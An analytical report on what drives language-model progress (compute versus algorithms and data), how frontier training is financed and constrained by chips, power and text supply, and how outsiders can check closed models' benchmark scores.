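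A newer analysis attributes an even larger share of performance at the frontier to compute, 80–90%. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, among training compute, progress shared by all developers, each company's own advantage, and traits of the individual model. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period, but the training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

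Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute used for the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold. Some models also used compute about 40 times as efficiently as others from the same company.

The frontier result is weak evidence about reasoning models. The top-scoring model in the last part of the data is GPT-4.5, and Mertens and colleagues calculated compute with the 6ND rule, which leaves out reinforcement learning. Their regression also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Jared Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. He could also be right, because his view concerns Anthropic and a later period.

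### Retraining the old methods

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training models with old and new methods themselves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer, the design from 2017 that nearly all current language models use. They replaced its newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

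Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. If the separate gains had multiplied together, the modern Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 because the improvements overlapped. Including estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and one further change of architecture brought the total to a factor of about 76, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

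Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss and found that the rest fell as a power of compute in both cases, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. An LSTM trained with compute C therefore has the same loss as a Transformer trained with an amount proportional to:

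C^(0.067 / 0.093) ≈ C^0.72

The Transformer's saving grows in proportion to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

The curves, when extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large training budget in 2023, imply that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and its benefit also grows with scale. All other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had attributed only about 20% of the total to the Transformer because they treated its advantage as a fixed factor of about seven.

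The total is very uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude. The total would fall to 485 if the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that few people have tried to tune large LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap. In their checks, the finding that a couple of changes produced most of the gain held up better than the estimate of the gain's size.

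### When the method needs the compute

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Lowering the constant in a scaling law cuts the compute needed by the same proportion in small and large runs, while improving the exponent saves a larger proportion as budgets rise. People often call a method scale-dependent if its benefit changes with the size of the training run.

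Davidson illustrates this with mixture of experts, an architecture that contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. In Davidson's made-up figures, it is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary "dense" model at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Suppose a company goes from a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP to a mixture-of-experts model at 10²⁵. Its effective compute, counted in what a dense model would need, grows 400,000-fold. The credit that each change receives depends on which one comes first in the calculation:

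| Order of the calculation | Gain from compute | Gain from the method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, then method | 100,000× | 4× |
| Method, then compute | about 364,000× | 1.1× |

Both rows are correct. The larger budget made the method valuable, which then increased what the extra compute could achieve, so there is no single correct way to divide credit for that part of the gain between compute and algorithms.

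Real mixture-of-experts models seem to behave this way. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study estimating a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and another estimating a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. The amounts differ, but in both studies the saving grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treated the saving as a constant factor of two, so they may have understated how much of the progress depends on scale.

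Some methods become less useful as compute grows. Forethought describes a paper that found that filtering out poor training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured pace of progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same methods. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of dense Transformers. A developer could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress for years just by using an existing method in larger training runs.

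Forethought used the first version of the study to calculate that efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold as compute budgets actually grew. This is hard to check using estimates from released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, had too few suitable models at different scales to test whether efficiency gains depended on compute.

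Compute also helps researchers find better methods. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer with a small budget may therefore adopt methods that don't help in large runs, or miss one whose advantage appears only in them.

These results count against the idea that scaling can replace new ideas. By the study's figures, an LSTM trained with a large 2023 compute budget would have performed only as well as an early Transformer trained with 1/352 as much compute. But most of the Transformer's advantage would not have shown up if compute budgets had not grown.

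### Better data or better models?

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training data fixed, so their experiments could not show how much improvements in data had helped. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the data and the model recipe. They trained models on combinations of seven recipes and seven text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

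This need not conflict with the large gain from the Transformer, because the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer. The studies also used different measures. Gundlach and colleagues compared losses on a fixed kind of text, while Patel and Han used benchmark scores, which can rise sharply when the training data resemble the questions. Moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest of both improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7, so these gains overlapped too.

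In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge also argues that data has mattered more than algorithms, though he sees signs that new architectures and training algorithms have begun to contribute more. Epoch AI finds the case for data plausible, noting that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data could explain that more easily than methods that depend on scale could.

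Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it kept large runs stable and stopped them from running out of memory, benefits that an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot show. Small models also have little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful data selection may help them more than it helps large ones.

### Do small models show that scaling is fading?

Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that size was becoming less important because new small models were beating old large ones. She gave the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best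 smaller model. Hooker attributed such results to better data and optimisation, and called the relationship between compute and performance increasingly strained.

Hooker later developed the argument in an essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises the essay's claim that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss and give "murky or inconsistent" results on practical tasks. Hooker has also acted on this view. Her company, Adaption Labs, is exploring ways for models to learn without the usual step of adjusting all their parameters, according to Fortune (2026).

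The examples mostly compare parameters, however, and a small model can use a lot of training compute. A commenter in tosh's discussion thread *Llama 3 8B is almost as good as Wizard 2 8x22B* notes that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. That is about 94 times as many as the Chinchilla rule suggests for a model of its size. The 6ND rule gives:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

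Llama 3 8B used more than twice the training compute of GPT-3, which has 22 times as many parameters, and also more than Chinchilla. Its extra training data do not fully explain its performance. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama 3 8B beat it with roughly a fifth of that compute. Better data and methods must account for the rest, but the fivefold gap in compute is much smaller than the 22-fold gap in size.

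Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading commercial models had also shrunk, to about a tenth of GPT-4's size by late 2024. A developer can still spend more on training a smaller model than it spent on a larger one.

Small models can also learn from the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. That figure leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first. Distillation is mainly a way to reproduce a large model's abilities with less compute, not to go far beyond them.

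A fairer test of whether scaling is fading compares large and small models of the same generation. Compute still mattered on that test in August 2025, when GPT-5 outscored gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released the same month but had trained with far less compute. Hooker likewise acknowledges in the lecture slides *The changing space of optimization* that the largest models rank higher on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. The fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score does not show that extra compute has stopped producing new abilities.

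Hooker's slides also include an argument that does not depend on such comparisons. Researchers can remove 90% of an image-recognition network's weights after training and lose only about 3% of its performance, mostly on rare examples. Hooker concludes that developers use an enormous amount of compute to learn a small slice of the data. Gwern Branwen, by contrast, expected the last small reductions in loss to bring reasoning and common sense. If the rare cases include the difficult problems that users most want solved, the extra compute may be worthwhile.

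### What would settle it

To measure how much compute, methods and data each contributed, an experiment would have to test old and new methods on both old and new data, as Patel and Han did, but at several much larger compute budgets. The range of budgets matters because small runs cannot show how a method whose effect depends on scale will perform in large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

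Researchers would also have to tune every combination separately. Gundlach and colleagues mention SGD, an older training algorithm that people long thought much worse than its successor for Transformers, until better settings nearly closed the gap. Researchers would need to give each model the same later training, so that differences in RL did not skew the comparison, and test each one on a fixed body of unseen text as well as on private tasks. If a model learned from a larger model's outputs, its compute total should include a share of the larger model's compute.

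Testing two generations of methods on two datasets at budgets of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would require twelve main runs totaling 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Tuning, repeats and RL could multiply that total several times, so a leading developer could run the experiment but most academic groups could not.

Davidson suggests that companies could run and publish a smaller test now by training a model with the new methods on the previous generation's compute budget. In the example of the 2025 and 2026 models, the newer methods at 10²⁵ FLOP might match what the older ones achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The efficiency gain would then be 2.5-fold at the old budget and 3.3-fold at the new one. Compute would account for 48% to 60% of the total improvement, depending on whether compute or methods are counted first, and the 12-point gap would measure how much the methods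 and the larger budget had helped each other.

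## Who pays for more compute, and what could stop the growth?

Four large cloud companies pay for most of the new computing capacity for AI, and in the third quarter of 2026 three of them spent more cash than their businesses brought in. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of that capacity with money from customers and investors. Training compute is still growing quickly, but shortages of power, chips, training text or investor money could slow it before the end of the decade.

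### What a frontier training run costs

The training compute of notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, doubling roughly every six months, according to Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is 14 times the estimate for GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. About half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so another model may have used more than GPT-6 Astra.

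OpenAI has not published what the run cost, but a rough calculation is possible. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that:

9.4 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 650 million GPU-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $1.3 billion. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, because newer chips do more work per dollar and OpenAI's prices are private. In a 2024 study with Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027.

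The final training run is only a small part of a developer's bill. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, which by the same calculation would cost under $140 million per model. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss* (Kanchwala) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. Ten runs of that size would cost less than a fifth of that total. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, synthetic data, RL and answering customers' requests.

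### Why steady progress needs multiplying budgets

Under a power law, cutting the loss by a given percentage always takes the same multiple of compute. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, a 4.3-fold increase in compute each year lowers the loss by 7% a year (4.3^−0.05 ≈ 0.93). The table projects this forward from GPT-6 Astra, with its loss set to 1. The last column assumes that a dollar buys 1.8 times as much training compute each year, which is roughly the growth of compute divided by the growth of cost in the historical estimates.

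| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Relative loss | Cost at constant prices | Cost with cheaper compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.00 | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 2027 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 0.93 | $5.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2028 | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 0.86 | $24 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 2029 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | 0.80 | $103 billion | $18 billion |
| 2030 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 0.75 | $444 billion | $42 billion |

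Cheaper compute makes a large difference by 2030, but the cost of a run still rises more than thirtyfold in four years. Some past savings came from changes that developers cannot repeat indefinitely, such as doing arithmetic with fewer digits. The table leaves out better training methods, which would reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss.

Companies of this size could afford a $42 billion run if it were their only expense. But a developer's other uses of its chips tend to grow as well, so the total supply of computing capacity has to keep up.

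### The cloud companies' spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their forecasts for the whole year total $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Not all of this spending is for AI, and the AI share covers running models as well as training them.

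If spending kept growing by 84% a year and compute kept getting cheaper at the rate assumed in the table, new capacity would grow about 3.3-fold a year. The largest training run could then keep growing 4.3-fold a year only by using a growing share of all the chips, which cannot go on for long.

The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Google has also promised $924 billion of future purchases. Fitzgerald still thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, because their executives have said spending will rise again.

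Shareholders' reactions varied. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, but its total revenue and earnings missed forecasts. Its shares fell almost 13%, partly because of slow growth in the search business. Amazon's shares fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4% after it reported 48% growth in its cloud service, Azure. Investors seem willing to accept the spending when the company has good results elsewhere.

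### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two developers' finances look very different. In the table, the adjusted margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, before deducting employees' stock pay.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.9 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7 billion | about $11.6 billion |
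| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Adjusted margin, second quarter | −150% | 19% |
| Adjusted margin, third quarter | −109% | 11% |

OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from leaks and from what it tells investors. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its 2025 accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of that year's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. OpenAI's adjusted loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although revenue rose by almost half, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) by the Chinese financial site 金融界, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Stock pay came to another $2.6 billion. The company is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has postponed its stock market listing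 until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares, and their value rose along with the company's. The operating loss was only $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Anthropic still warned investors to expect further losses.

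Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened 34% above the $83 offer price, which briefly valued the company at over $2 trillion. They closed just over $97, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that US share indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors were therefore still eager to fund a leading AI developer when the wider market was weak.

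Anthropic will need the money for its computing contracts. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft of the prospectus put them at $518 billion and said the company largely could not cancel them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At the third quarter's pace, $518 billion is almost eight years of revenue and $800 billion almost twelve. Anthropic had $131 billion before the listing. Even if it received all the proceeds from the listing, it would have about two-fifths of the $518 billion. The rest depends on customers who have not yet bought anything, or on more investors.

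### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money AI developers spend on compute comes from the companies that sell it to them. Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) defines a circular deal as one in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a significant customer. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends it all on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company can report $10 billion of sales, and the developer gets its computing, before anyone outside the deal has paid for AI.

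Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google about $114.5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026). Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. If they invested the full amounts, their money would cover about a third of Anthropic's commitments to them. The arrangement speeds up the building of data centres, but Anthropic still has to find most of the money elsewhere.

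Borrowing adds another risk. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, says that AI investment once relied mostly on companies' own funds and now depends on debt and complicated financing. Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS is concerned that companies disclose the terms poorly and may pledge the same asset to several lenders. Meta has used complicated financing for its data centres in Louisiana and Texas. According to Fitzgerald, Meta pays for 20% of their expected cost of $41 billion and will later rent them, so its capital expenditure excludes most of the cost during construction.

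In June, the BIS warned that an AI investment bust could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web, *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*, 2026). By October, bond yields had reached their highest level in a decade, which makes debt-funded data centres more expensive. A company that pays from its own profits can get through a bad year, but one that borrows may have to stop building when lenders get nervous, even if its models are improving on schedule.

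### What the optimists and the pessimists assume

Optimists point out that customers want more computing than cloud companies can sell. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was over 13 times its level a year earlier.

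This case requires that models keep taking on more valuable work, or that existing models be used much more widely, while the cost of running them falls. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse takes a lot of compute to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Anthropic's plans depend more on future capability. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor who believes this is betting that AI can build better AI, which scaling laws do not predict.

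The pessimists could be right even if models keep improving. SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), a guest column by Jason Bloomberg, argues that AI may become more expensive per unit as it grows. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but an AI developer has to pay for the computing behind every answer. Cloud companies also pay for every server, but their costs per unit fell as they expanded. Bloomberg doubts that AI developers' costs will fall in the same way.

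The companies' accounts so far are inconclusive. Anthropic spent $1.13 for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, $0.81 in the second and $0.89 in the third, by its adjusted measure. OpenAI's costs per dollar of revenue fell from $2.50 in the second quarter to $2.09 in the third. These ratios mostly improved as the companies grew, which counts against Bloomberg's prediction, but they depend on prices as well as the cost of computing. OpenAI cut its prices that year, and a price war can ruin margins even if every answer gets cheaper to produce.

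Another doubt is whether customers benefit enough from AI to keep spending more on it. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The other companies may have saved more, and a survey of savings would miss the benefits to companies that use AI to do new things. The survey also came out in June, before GPT-6 Astra. It gives more reason to doubt the fastest revenue forecasts than to expect revenue to fall.

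So someone can accept the everyday version of the scaling hypothesis and still be pessimistic about AI companies, while an optimist can expect profits from models that already exist. They disagree mostly about whether the extra ability will be worth its price and who will keep the profit.

### Chips, memory and power

The pause in larger pretraining runs around 2025 shows how a shortage of chips can look like a failure of scaling. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after GPT-5, reports estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. By then, reasoning models had shown that RL could improve models with less compute, so OpenAI had good reason to postpone a giant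 run.

You's forecast did not include a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's estimated total training compute came within 6% of that figure, although some of it may have been used for reinforcement learning (RL). This fits the backlog explanation for OpenAI's loss curve, in which a chip shortage was one cause of the delay.

In the longer term, releasing a hundredfold larger model every two years would require ten times the capacity each year, which You considered unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require almost five times as much each year, which You called ambitious but perhaps feasible. The historical 4.3-fold growth is close to that upper limit.

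More funding does not immediately produce more chips. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) said that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, along with delays in connecting to the electricity grid, were holding back data centres. Packaging joins an AI processor to stacks of very fast memory on a shared base, and few factories can do it at this scale. If the memory is too slow, the processor sits idle while it waits for the model's parameters. All developers buy from the same few suppliers, so a company that bids more can get chips sooner, but total supply stays the same until new factories open.

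The main difficulty with power is supplying enough of it in one place at one time. With the H100 figures used above and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, GPT-6 Astra's training would use roughly 0.9 terawatt-hours, or about 0.2% of the roughly 485 terawatt-hours the world's data centres used in 2025. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost around $73 million, a small part of the $1.3 billion. But finishing in 100 days would take about 270,000 chips drawing 380 megawatts at once. If compute grew 4.3-fold a year for two more years and chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, a 100-day run would need about 3.6 gigawatts, the output of three or four large nuclear reactors.

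A developer can spread a training run over several sites so that no single grid connection has to supply all the power, though this makes the run less efficient. Even so, the IEA says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and it expects that developers will not build all of them. It projects that data centres worldwide will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about double the 2025 figure. Their electricity use would therefore grow much more slowly than 4.3-fold a year, though more efficient chips and a larger share of power for AI would make up part of the difference.

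Delays have already affected spending. Microsoft had the money and the customers, but it lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

### How much text is left?

The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter can be used to estimate roughly how much text larger runs need. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, training compute is C = 6ND, which becomes 120N² when D = 20N. A run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore train a model of about 2.8 trillion parameters on 56 trillion tokens. Data should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 4.3-fold a year, the text needed about doubles each year.

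Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with an interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Training runs that followed the rule would reach 300 trillion tokens in early 2029, or sooner if developers gave small models extra tokens. The estimate excludes private text, such as emails, which developers mostly cannot use.

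They can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023 with about 400 training runs, and fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R / 15.4))]

U is the amount of unique text, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ the equivalent amount of fresh text. It gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text |
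|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × |
| 4 | 3.7 × |
| 16 | 10.6 × |
| 40 | 15.2 × |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as having four times as much text. After that, each pass adds less, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than about 16 times the original text. With the need for text doubling every year, four passes would postpone the shortage by almost two years. The study's models had up to 9 billion parameters, so these figures are uncertain for far larger models, especially because large models memorise repeated text more easily.

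Synthetic data could postpone it further. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output, the models get worse, and rare content disappears first. This effect, known as model collapse, depends on discarding the human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the error stays bounded if developers add the synthetic text to the original data, which is closer to what they do in practice.

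It is easier to keep synthetic data from damaging a model than to use it to teach the model something new. Maini and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite messy web pages in clearer styles, and training on a mixture of the original and rewritten pages was about three times as fast. Rewriting makes existing facts easier to learn, but it cannot add missing ones. Keeping only the solutions that pass an automatic check adds information, but no comparable check exists for history or good judgement. Synthetic data therefore probably helps some subjects more than others, and a developer that relied on it heavily might see its gains concentrate in subjects where computers can mark the answers.

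OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026, well before the dates in this calculation, so the fall is weak evidence about what happens when the text runs out.

### Do benchmark scores bring in money?

Developers use scores to promote their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Customers and investors read the same announcements, but this does not show that investors act on them.

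The available investor material puts more weight on business results. In June 2026 the financial data company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10, based on capital efficiency, revenue quality, compute independence, governance and "moat durability", or how well the company can hold off competitors. Revenue quality had the largest weight, at 25%. Benchmark scores had no category of their own, though they could influence the moat durability score. Fitzgerald counted how often executives mentioned superintelligence on quarterly calls with investors and found no mentions at Amazon or Google.

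There is better evidence of an indirect link, in which good models attract customers and the revenue attracts investors. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's rebound partly to demand for its newer models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic grew more slowly that quarter because its models had become weaker compared with the competition. But OpenAI also cut prices and sold more to businesses, and customers can judge a model by trying it on their own work. It is plausible but undocumented that benchmark scores themselves persuade customers or investors.

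A company still has an incentive to report good scores, because it only has to believe that they might raise its value. At its first closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.7 trillion. One percent of that is about $17 billion, more than its revenue for the first half of the year. Choosing a favourable benchmark or a generous harness costs almost nothing by comparison. Companies raising money privately have the same incentive.

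Securities law does give a listed company a reason to report accurately, since shareholders can sue over misleading statements. But it works best against outright falsehoods, and a company that publishes ten true scores and omits five worse ones is much harder to challenge. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has passed judgement on the prospectus's accuracy. An auditor must examine a listed company's annual accounts, but no equivalent rule covers benchmark scores.

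Reports of a company's revenue can differ widely, even though revenue is far easier to define than capability. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

### Why funding is not evidence that scaling works

Staff at AI companies see results that outsiders cannot, so the companies' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars is some evidence that they believe larger models will be better. But most of the money comes from people who see little more than the public does. If investors bought Anthropic's shares because of its published results, counting both the results and the share price as support for scaling would count the same evidence twice.

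A cloud company can profit from a new data centre by running today's models for more customers, whether or not the next model is better. It may also build because it fears losing customers to rivals that are building. Some of the spending in the coming years will reflect earlier decisions, since Anthropic's large cloud contracts run for seven to ten years and it cannot easily get out of them.

If lenders withdrew or a price war wiped out profits, training compute would stop growing and progress would probably slow, even if every scaling law still held. A chart of ability over time would look the same as if scaling had stopped working, so it would be easy to mistake a lack of money for a failure of scaling.

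## Can an outsider check a closed model's score?

Developers gain financially from high scores, so it matters whether outsiders can check them. Once a model is released, an outsider can pay for access and run many of the same benchmarks, which usually gives a fair idea of what customers are getting. Outsiders can seldom repeat the developer's test exactly, because the developer may have used another version of the model, more computation or questions that nobody else can see. In the best-documented disputes, most discrepancies came from differences in setup and from faulty tests, with no sign that anyone invented results. Meta's handling of Llama 4 in 2025 comes closest to fraud.

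### What goes into a score

Suppose a company announces that its new model solved 75% of a 500-question test. That score depends on seven choices, and outsiders can check some of them much better than others.

| Part of the score | What an outsider can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Ask the paid service for a model by name | Whether the company tested the same version |
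| Prompt | Copy a published prompt or write a new one | The company's exact wording and any built-in instructions |
| Harness | Use a public harness | The company's internal tools and control program |
| Token budget | Choose among the settings on sale | Larger budgets used inside the company |
| Number of attempts | Repeat the test as often as money allows | How many runs the company made and which it reported |
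| Question set | Run the public questions | Private questions, and whether the model trained on any of them |
| Grader | Rerun a published scoring program | Private answer keys and human graders' decisions |

A model's name does not always refer to the same model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on easy questions. It left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired that model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Outsiders could therefore no longer check old scores for the retired model.

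The token budget can affect a score as much as the choice of model. On the same easy questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 79% correctly at its low effort setting and 92% at its maximum. Both scores are valid, so a score published without the effort setting is hard to check.

Rerunning a test need not be expensive. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 previously unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, and running GPT-6 Astra on all 50 with web access cost $116. The researchers published the problems and the full configuration so that others could repeat the test. They warned that their choice of harness may have affected the results. They ran the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in OpenAI's Codex and GLM 5.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and they noted that other pairings might do better.

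Outsiders have the least access to the training data of a closed model. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in that data, can raise a score without improving the model. If a model would solve 70% of a test unaided and has memorised the answers to a random 10% of it, it will score about 73%. That three-point gain looks just like ordinary progress. Keeping test questions private reduces the risk, but outsiders then cannot check them for mistakes, and every test of a closed model still sends the questions to the developer's servers. Developers of closed models also usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which makes it harder to tell whether the model worked out an answer or remembered it.

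Some outside checks cover only part of the process. For one analysis of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI graded 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had carried out. OpenAI therefore could not have graded the answers too generously, but Epoch AI did not control how the model produced them.

### How much of a difference is chance?

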